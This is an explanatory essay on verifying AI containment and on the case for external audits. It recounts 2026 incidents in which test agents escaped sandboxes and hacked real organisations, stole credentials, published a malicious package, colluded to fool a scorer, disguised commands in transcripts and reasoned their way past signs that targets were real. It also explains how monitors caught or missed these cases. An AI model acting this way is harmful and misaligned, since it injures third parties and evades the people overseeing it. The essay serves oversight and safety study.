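# Independent Verification of AI Containment and the Role of External Audits

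## What AI containment is, and what it means to verify it

AI containment is the set of technical and organisational barriers that limit what an AI system can reach or affect. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long run untrusted programs inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment with narrow permissions. Containment matters more for AI now that developers run their models as *agents*, which work towards a goal over many steps by writing code, running commands and using other software. An agent with a network connection can act directly on other people's computers, whereas a chatbot that only produces text does harm through the people who read it. In 2026, agents under test at several organisations acted on other people's computers in this way.

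The *operator* is the party that runs the AI system and is responsible for its containment. It may be the company that developed the model, a vendor paid to test it, or a government laboratory. Verifying containment means establishing, with evidence, that the barriers are where the operator says they are and that they work. Operators do some of this themselves. Whether outsiders should do it too, and how much they could find out, are harder questions. People discussing them can easily misunderstand each other because many of the terms have more than one meaning.

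"Sandbox" can mean a containment environment, but Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers also use the word for simulators, virtual copies of physical equipment and supervised trials. A "regulatory sandbox" is a legal arrangement for limited experiments supervised by an authority, and it may involve no technical barrier.

### The layers of containment

A sandbox usually confines a model's actions rather than the model itself. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, explains how this works. The model runs outside the sandbox, and testing software, also outside, takes the commands the model produces and executes them inside. AISI classifies the confinement along three axes: which tools the model may use, whether it can break through to the host machine, and what it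 can contact over the network.

Network isolation is the layer of containment most people have in mind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now asks of outside testers. Cybersecurity tests should have no internet access by default. The only connection out of the test environment should be to the model's API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model, and the API keys should be kept outside the environment.

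Containment also involves limiting an agent's permissions and credentials. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving agents a restricted view of the file system and no access to credentials (passwords, keys, tokens) without an explicit grant. Credentials deserve more attention than they get, because an agent that finds a working password for another machine can get into it without bypassing any security control.

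Monitoring counts as a barrier only when it can intervene. Anthropic built a classifier, an automated filter, that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Reviewing logs afterward is useful, but it can't prevent actions the agent has already taken.

Physical security matters most for robots. Singh and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot on a test stand, where a guarded work area forms part of the boundary and a safety relay trips if the gripper presses too hard. For software, physical security mostly means controlling who has physical access to the machines.

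The last part of containment is staff procedures, which are tedious and easy to skip. Staff have to check the configuration before each run, review changes to the infrastructure, and agree with any partner on the intended set-up. Anthropic conceded in August 2026 that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured environment, when it needed several.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* states the condition all of this depends on: a sandbox protects completely only if every relevant effect passes through it. One helper program running outside the sandbox, or one unfiltered channel, is enough to undo the other protections.

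### The boundary on paper, in the machines and in the prompt

The *containment boundary* is the line between what a system is permitted to reach and everything else. It has three versions. The boundary as specified is what the responsible people wrote down or agreed. The boundary as built is what the firewall rules and accounts actually allow. The boundary as presented to the model is the account of it in the prompt, the text that sets the model's task and describes its surroundings.

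These can all differ. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but the machines had it. Anthropic attributes the gap to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular, the evaluation vendor (a company that builds or runs tests of AI models for developers) whose environment was used. In a misconfiguration, the built boundary differs from the specified one. A misunderstanding suggests that the two companies never shared a specification, so there was nothing to check the machines against. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with customers, which makes the second explanation at least plausible. A verifier should probably ask for the written specification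 before examining the firewall.

The prompt can't block network traffic, but it affects what happens when the real barriers fail. Anthropic now tells testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and to avoid claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and could lead the model to treat real systems as part of the test.

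### What a system can reach and what it may do

An AI system can stay within the limits on what it can access and still take actions it isn't authorised to take. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave agents access to the open internet. No agent escaped its sandbox, but in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. An inspector who checked the firewall against its specification could have passed this set-up.

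Technical controls limit what an agent can reach, and a checker can inspect and test them before a run starts. Limits on what the agent is authorized to do are set by rules, so a checker can find a breach only if those rules exist and can be compared with what the agent did. AISI had not specifically instructed its agents not to exploit the open internet or manipulate people; it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. Anthropic likewise reported, in its September 2026 assessment of four incidents, that none of the prompts had stated which systems were in scope.

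Anthropic has since adopted a remedy that makes authority easier to check. Every prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and a live monitor should receive the same list and end any run that violates it. An outsider can then ask to see the list, confirm that the monitor has it, and stage a violation to see whether the run stops.

### From "the model is sandboxed" to a claim someone can check

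"The model is sandboxed" is close to useless as an assurance. It leaves open which model, in which sandbox, shut off from what, and when. A version that somebody could confirm or refute would run more like this:

> From 1 to 14 October, agents running model version M in environment V, under firewall rules F, could open network connections only to the model's own API and held no credentials for any system outside the test network.

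This statement names the system, the configuration, the forbidden destinations and the period, so a checker can examine each one. The checker can ask whether version M was the one that ran or the developer had swapped in a newer one on the ninth, whether the rules on the machine match the rules in the file, and whether "no connection" covers the developer's own internal network as well as the internet.

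The forbidden destinations need the most care, because a claim can be true without addressing the reader's concern. In one experiment, AISI blocked an agent's access to all external networks, apart from internal relays to the language models, and prompted it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute from domain names in the network settings and security certificates, inferred the full name of the person running it, and pieced together part of the institute's cloud infrastructure. It would have been accurate to say that the agent had no access to the internet, but false to say that it could not learn who was testing it.

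The period matters because conditions outside the sandbox can change even if the sandbox doesn't. Irregular notes that a company name invented for a test can later match a real web address, since people register new ones all the time, so it wants to recheck its tests before each run.

Complete logs can establish that an agent opened no connection, but not that it was unable to open one. The second claim covers everything the agent might have tried, so a hundred failed attempts support it without proving it.

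The claim then needs evidence. Singh and colleagues divide a sandbox into eight components: the AI system being tested (U), its surroundings (E), the boundary (B), the inputs the experimenter controls (C), the monitoring (M), the means of intervening (I), the preserved evidence (A) and the remaining risk (R). The notation is mainly useful as a checklist. They argue that a claim needs both a description of the apparatus and a surviving record of the run. They add a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. If the firewall logs for three of the fourteen days are missing, the claim about what the agents did can cover only the other eleven, however good the rest of the evidence is.

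Engineers in other safety-critical fields call the finished product an *assurance case*. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), an international standard, defines it as an auditable argument that uses tangible evidence to support a claim in a given context. The standard also requires information about the evidence, including its scope, its uncertainty and the credibility of its source. The case's owner must maintain it as the system changes.

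### Who is checking, and what kind of check it is

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the standard terms for who performs a check. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the thing being examined, or that is itself being examined. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a customer or a regulator that protects consumers and the public. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

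Under the standard's notes, an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still performs a first-party check. Also under the notes, the labels do not depend on who is a party to a contract. AI companies often use "third-party" in the contract sense, for any outside firm they deal with. For containment, a *third party* is one that neither runs the system nor has a stake in the result of the check.

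The terms below describe different kinds of check. The first four definitions come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies. The last two follow ISO/IEC.

| Term | Meaning | Applied to a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming whether a specific claim is true | Checking that the firewall blocks every forbidden address |
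| Evaluation | Measuring or analysing properties of a system or organisation | Measuring how often agents try to get out |
| Assessment | Any work that involves evaluation, verification or both | Either of the above, rigorous or informal |
| Audit | A systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, to assure others that statements are accurate or standards met | Examining settings, logs and staff practice, then issuing a conclusion |
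| Certification | A third party's formal statement that something meets stated requirements | A certificate that a test facility meets a containment standard |
| Accreditation | A third party's formal statement that a checking body is competent, impartial and consistent | Recognition of the firm that issues the certificates |

The most common mistake is confusing an evaluation with an audit. When an outside firm evaluates a new model for hacking ability, the result describes what the model can do and gives no information about how well it was contained during the test. The runs that went wrong in 2026 were evaluations, and some of them took place in an outside firm's environment.

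An audit need not be external. The definition requires a qualified party, which can be a company's own internal auditor. Brundage and colleagues advocate a narrower kind of audit, done by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. The term "certification" is less ambiguous, because ISO/IEC reserve it for third parties and call a provider's own statement a *declaration*.

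The two sources define verification slightly differently. ISO/IEC use *verification* for claims about events that have already happened or results that already exist, and *validation* for claims about an intended future use. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for any specific claim, commitment or property. Their usage is more convenient, but the older distinction is a useful reminder that a sandbox holding last month is evidence, but not proof, that it will hold next month.

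### A hard case: the vendor's environment

Anthropic ran its model in an environment built by Irregular, a paid vendor. The model lacked the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products, and Anthropic wrote the prompt. Irregular chose the fictional targets, and it describes the network as its own and the AI laboratories as its customers.

It is most sensible to treat both the developer and the vendor as operators, each of its own part, and they should have agreed in advance which part was whose. The developer has the stronger claim to that role because it decides whether the model runs and with which safeguards. Anthropic, the developer, halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts. But the vendor had built the network and could disable the test, which it also did. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is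 a decent attitude for a review after the fact but does not settle who should have checked the connection beforehand.

Whether an assessment is third-party depends on what is being assessed. Anthropic says that partners of this kind provide "independent, third-party assessments of our models". That is defensible for the model's hacking ability, with a caveat about who pays. It cannot be right for the containment, because Irregular would be checking its own work, which is a first-party check by the ISO/IEC definition. If Anthropic inspects the environment before using it, that is a second-party check, made by a customer on a supplier. It would be useful, but Anthropic is also an operator with a stake in the answer, so the public would have reason to want more. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, comes much closer to being a third party. It neither built the environment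 nor ran the tests, and Anthropic has signed an agreement for it to investigate the incidents.

The need for outside review also applies to government testers. AISI is an outsider to the companies whose models it tests, but it operated its own test environment, and it too has said it intends to have METR review what happened there.

### High-risk deployment

For containment, "deployment" has to cover more than a product with customers, which is what the word usually suggests. Brundage and colleagues also count a company's internal use of a model, and argue that audits should cover it. But their definition requires direct, economically relevant use, which would leave out a model that is only being tested.

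A *high-risk deployment*, for the purposes of containment, is any setting in which a capable AI system has enough access, or few enough safeguards, that a failure of its barriers could seriously harm people outside. (Statutes use "high-risk" in other senses, often tied to a system's purpose.) A public product can qualify, and so can a coding agent with broad access to a company's internal systems. Pre-release testing also belongs in the category, and may be the most exposed setting of all, because testers deliberately switch off safeguards to see what the underlying model can do and set it tasks such as breaking into computers. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its generally available models, which were absent from the test environment, would have blocked the behaviour in its July incidents.

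## The containment failures of 2026 and who discovered them

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Meta and Google each disclosed, or confirmed after journalists had learned of it, that AI agents in their tests had acted on computers belonging to third parties. Every case raises the same four questions: what boundary the operator claimed, who was responsible for it, who had checked it, and who found the failure. The published accounts contain the least information about who had checked the boundary.

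### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI (2026) called its test environment "highly isolated" in that first account. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. The models were supposed to have access to only one internal server, through which they could install software packages. OpenAI built and ran the environment itself, using JFrog's Artifactory as the package server.

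In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July, when agents began using a previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the public internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. They used passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production workers (the programs that process users' datasets) and download four private code repositories. This went on until 13 July.

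The agents' isolation from one another failed, as did the boundary between them and the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages on the package server, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the group's main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

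Hugging Face found the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring flagged the compromise, and its staff closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

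OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and concerned a separate problem in which agents had seized control of parts of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its clean-up and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Neither company could have connected the two incidents from its own records alone. In its first announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is fair for the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already found, stopped and publicised the intrusion, which was the part that mattered outside OpenAI.

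OpenAI had also had earlier chances to notice:

- On 26 May, agents in training used a flaw in the same package server to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and getting online when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
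- On 5 July, after the server had crashed under the agents' traffic, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were out again the next day through a different flaw.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although their responders had described it in June. OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" on 21 July, sixteen days after its staff found that agents controlled the only server connecting it to anything else.

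OpenAI describes only its own controls and monitoring, and names no outside organization that had checked the boundary before the breach. The three outside organizations it mentions all came in afterwards: the security company CrowdStrike, METR, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the control of AI systems.

### The open connection in Irregular's environment

The OpenAI announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic started reading transcripts on 23 July and had found three incidents by the following day. In all, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents comprised six of those runs and involved break-ins at three real organisations.

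The claimed boundary was simply that the simulation had no internet access. Irregular's machines were in fact connected, but nobody had checked effectively and neither company knew. Anthropic lists three measures that might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: testing every internet path before the runs began, watching the logs live, and reading transcripts and network records more thoroughly.

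All of the exercises were "capture the flag" contests, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

In four runs, the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious damage in the three incidents.

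Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's leaked credentials to get further into its infrastructure. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, but nobody traced it to Anthropic.

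An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face would have known about its intrusion whatever OpenAI did, but these two companies learned of theirs only because Anthropic looked for such incidents, three months after the earliest of the three.

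The review was also incomplete, because the AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set from other environments connected to the internet. Anthropic staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for an upcoming outside investigation by METR. These transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. The incident showed that at least one of the vendor's environments had been connected to the internet six months before anyone noticed.

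Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than the July review, but a Claude model judged the conduct of Claude models. Anthropic also decided what counted as similarly severe, so the evidence doesn't rule out less severe cases.

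### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) On this account, the models had behaved more or less reasonably given what they had been told. Their repeated statements that they were in a simulation showed that they believed it.

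The company withdrew that explanation in September. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models themselves had shown biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

The most useful evidence came from re-running the models from points partway through the original transcripts with altered information. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it became more willing to mention possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when it had unambiguous proof. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of the evidence, without the history of the run, were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. The original had also looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed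 to open an email account so that it could register with PyPI. A person doing that would probably have begun to doubt that the environment was simulated.

The other two models did somewhat better. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that it was allowed to attack it. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The research model's decision to stop was one of Anthropic's reasons for "cautious optimism" in July. But the model kept attacking in most re-runs, so Anthropic now thinks the original decision to stop may have been luck.

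Anthropic admits that Claude's statements did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It had published within a week of finding the first suspicious transcripts, and that speed had some value for the victims. Still, for more than a month the public had only the account more favourable to the models, and it came from the company that sells them. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting that account unprompted and to its own disadvantage, but an outsider reading only the July post could not have corrected it.

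The September work also tested whether Anthropic's monitors would have caught the incidents. The new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. The filters against hacking on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have stopped the three incidents disclosed in July. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

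A newer set of offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, did worse. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most misaligned. Because the model had persistently argued that its surroundings were simulated, the monitors classified its actions as causing no real harm. An auditor who relies on such a monitor to choose which transcripts to read will miss the same case.

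A related problem in the OpenAI incident was that the agents interfered with the record itself. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands. This interference was all small in scale, and the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, but an investigator would have to rely on the same transcripts.

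Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models, but its pre-release audits had not revealed anything this severe. Those audits had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. When researchers built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30 per cent. These runs were simulated, so it is unclear how often the models would act this way on the real internet.

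### The same fault at three more developers

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI that OpenAI had a case too, separate from the one at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), the pattern was almost identical. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the environment was connected by mistake, and a fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real website through a basic weakness.

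Meta's case became public through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered and changed a company's systems after an error in setting up a sandbox during work with Irregular. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) noted that a configuration error had made access possible in the Meta and Anthropic cases, whereas OpenAI's agents had found their own way to the internet.

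Google's case was the earliest of these three but the last to become public. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), the Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May during one of Irregular's tests. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Irregular says it notified all the affected laboratories in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. The programmer Simon Willison's running log of these cases, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), records that Google explained its silence by saying the model had done the companies no harm and had broken off each intrusion.

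Four of the leading AI developers used the same vendor. By their own accounts, none of them noticed the open connection until Anthropic began reading old transcripts because of an unrelated breach at a competitor.

### The UK government's tester

The AI Security Institute's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. The institute was running seven models against two simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

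The claimed boundary was therefore a rule about conduct, which allowed agents to attack only the simulated networks. OpenAI, one of whose models took part, says the prompt named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems. AISI alone was responsible for the set-up. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

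AISI counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused. Some faulty prompts made the task look impossible within the rules, which may have led agents to break them. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts explain only part of the behavior.

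AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, when general network monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity service. They ended every run within an hour. No monitoring designed for the test tracked the agents while they worked. Before AISI ended the run, a member of the public challenged the code as malicious, and the agent argued back and edited its earlier posts.

AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it and that no technical barrier would have prevented it if people had been less careful.

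### Cases that outsiders dug up

People outside OpenAI announced more breaches in the autumn. According to Willison's log, four independent researchers discovered that OpenAI agents working on web research had exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis over several weeks. Three of the four then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public repository for Ruby software, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own records and found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases.

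In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents. Its agents had tried to get into various government websites and had sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to *The New York Times*, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). They had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, none of which were processed. Anthropic's post did not name the websites; the newspaper learned about the State Department from two people who knew of the incidents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and nineteen to August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that White House officials had responded with a reporting mandate.

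The list of known incidents is probably incomplete, because it includes only those that a victim noticed, that an operator chose to look for and publish, or that journalists or researchers learned about.

### Which failures a boundary check would have caught

| Case | Boundary claimed | Responsible | Checked beforehand by | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | One internal package server, nothing beyond it | OpenAI | OpenAI's own staff | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the link days later |
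| Anthropic and Irregular | No internet access | Both companies | Nobody effectively | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google with Irregular | No internet access | Each developer, with Irregular | Nobody effectively | Irregular notified the developers, after Anthropic's discovery |
| AISI | Attack only the simulated networks; internet open for tools | AISI | AISI, through a risk judgement it had not updated | AISI's security staff, after a member of the public had objected |

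An outside auditor would almost certainly have caught the fault in Irregular's environment just by trying to connect to the internet from one of the test machines. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

A checker would have needed access to the actual machines, because the prompts all stated that there was no internet access and someone who reviewed only the paperwork would have been reassured. Either company could also have run the same test itself in a few minutes, so these cases are strong evidence that containment should be checked but weaker evidence about who should check it.

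The Hugging Face breach would have been much harder for an outside audit to catch. Direct connections to the internet were blocked, so the environment would have passed a simple test for them. An outside team inspecting it on 7 July, just after OpenAI had repaired the package server and restarted its tests, could have confirmed every repair and still missed the flaw that agents used the following day, because nobody knew it existed.

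A reviewer of the design might have done better, because OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials to a single complicated server, and the first message board required nothing more. The best-placed person would have had access to the alerts from May, June and early July and the authority to insist on an answer. It is unclear whether that person would have stopped the tests, since OpenAI's responders had much of the same information and let the tests continue.

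OpenAI concludes that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because production environments change quickly and small mistakes creep in. It wants AI agents to attack its defences continuously to test whether they still hold. This would work very well for a fault like Irregular's, but it may do less about flaws that the testing agents miss and the tested agents later find.

Checking the boundary would have helped least at AISI, where the network worked as the institute had configured it. A reviewer allowed to challenge the specification might have asked the more useful question of whether agents this capable should have had open internet access at all with their filters off. The same problem applies to the agents that wrote to public wikis, because their task was web research and they had some web access by design. In such cases, somebody has to monitor what the agents do with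 their access.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable. That seems right for OpenAI's and AISI's cases, but it is too pessimistic about the vendor's environment, where an ordinary closed connection would have protected the companies affected by tests for four developers.

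AISI's incident is also evidence that outsiders are not naturally better at containment. The institute has no product to sell. It publishes sandboxing guidance that other testers use, which recommends fitting the sandbox to the test, and it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Several developers had hired Irregular, another outside specialist, for its expertise. Both organizations operated their own test environments, and nobody independent was checking them.

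## Why someone other than the operator should check

The failures of 2026 leave open whether the person who checks a boundary has to come from outside. The argument for an outsider has five premises:

1. People outside the operator bear the harm when containment fails, and they cannot see the barriers.
2. The operator gains from speed and from a favourable finding.
3. The operator's staff share assumptions, so they tend to miss the same things.
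4. An outside checker's mistakes overlap less with theirs.
5. The outsider's finding can change what happens.

### Harm to people who cannot see the barriers

The security company whose credentials Mythos 5 stole had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic, the company runs a scanner that routinely installs Python packages to look for malware, and the scanner picked up the model's package. The model did not know the company existed, and the company had no reason to ask how Anthropic isolated its tests and no way to find out. Brundage and colleagues argue that this is true of AI companies in general, because outsiders bear risks that they can do little to examine or contest.

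Some victims, such as Hugging Face and PyPI, noticed a great deal, but only once the attacks were under way. Neither could have inspected OpenAI's package server or Irregular's network beforehand, and other victims noticed nothing.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for an operator to publish its containment arrangements, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Published firewall rules would also help anyone trying to get past them. So the people at risk need somebody to inspect the arrangements on their behalf, and a reason to believe that person.

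### What the operator stands to gain

Checking a sandbox takes time, and delays in testing may delay a product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow what they examine or to approve a system early. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, quotes Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, on how companies decide about outside scrutiny: "They kind of write their own rules." Brundage is well informed, but he is hardly neutral because he now runs an institute that campaigns for audits.

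Comparing what a company wrote privately with what it published gives better evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same report Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

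The public sentence wasn't false, and Anthropic had privately thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the published wording was more comfortable, and it took an outsider with access to both versions to point that out. This case concerns research speed rather than containment, but Anthropic's first explanation of its July incidents was also wrong in a way that favoured the company.

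But operators also have strong reasons to want containment that works. A break-in by their own model would be embarrassing and could be expensive. Containment can also fail when there is no commercial motive. Nobody profited from the open connection at Irregular, and AISI's tests went wrong even though it has nothing to sell.

Self-interest therefore explains rather little about why the barriers failed in 2026, but more about what the public heard and when. An operator has strong reason to find out privately that its containment fails and much less reason to announce it. Google confirmed its incidents only when a newspaper reported them. An auditor whom the operator picks and pays may have a similar incentive not to disclose failures, so hiring one does not by itself remove the problem.

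### What the staff take for granted

Brundage and colleagues cite organisational psychology research on *groupthink*, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. OpenAI's decision to continue its tests after the June alert looks like an example, but an overworked team that had never agreed on what should trigger a shutdown might have done the same without groupthink.

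METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide more direct evidence, because the reviewers worked from the company's own evidence and recorded their disagreements. In its review of a pilot report, METR (2025) objected to the claim that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The report had not defined these tasks precisely, and METR thought some of its conclusions about monitoring might be overconfident. METR (2026) questioned the strength of the reasoning in several places in a later report on sabotage risk. Its main worry was that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the alignment test results.

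These gaps are in the argument rather than the data. In 2025 METR found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete, with few places where a little more information could have significantly changed its opinion. Capable staff who had stopped questioning a few of their own steps would leave roughly this pattern, although some of it may be ordinary disagreement between experts.

The main argument for having the operator check is that it knows the system best. An outsider may spend the first week learning what the on-call engineer could have explained in a short conversation. That ignorance is a handicap when the question is difficult, such as whether agents could take over a package server, but it can help when the question is simple. An engineer who is sure that a machine has no internet connection has little reason to try opening one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set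 their own measures and criteria instead of validating those the company has selected. Under that arrangement, the operator's engineers would explain the system and the outsider would choose the tests.

Outsiders can share the operator's assumptions too, as Irregular's ignorance of the open connection shows.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

A second check is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. Suppose the operator misses an open path 10 per cent of the time and a second checker misses one 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of cases. The figure rises the more their errors are correlated.

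Let X equal 1 when the operator misses an open path and 0 when it finds one, and let Y do the same for the second checker. Their averages are the miss rates, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The product XY equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the probability that both miss. The covariance of X and Y is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

> Cov(X, Y) = P(both miss) − ab

The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability a and otherwise 0 has variance a(1 − a), so rearranging gives:

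> P(both miss) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

The standard deviations are √0.09 = 0.3 and √0.16 = 0.4, and their product is 0.12, so the probability that both miss is 0.02 + 0.12r.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the operator's misses that the second checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| 2/3 | 10% | 0% |

At r = 0.5 the pair misses 8 per cent, barely better than the operator's 10 per cent alone. The correlation cannot exceed two-thirds in this example, because two checkers cannot both miss a path more often than the better one does. When it reaches two-thirds, the second checker catches nothing that the operator misses.

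The same formula shows when a less skilled outsider is more useful than a skilled colleague. If a colleague misses 10 per cent of paths and their errors correlate with the operator's at 0.5, the joint miss rate falls to 5.5 per cent. An outsider who misses 30 per cent but errs independently brings it down to 3 per cent. If the outsider's errors also correlate at 0.5, however, the joint rate is 9.9 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent that the operator misses alone.

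### The Knight–Leveson experiment

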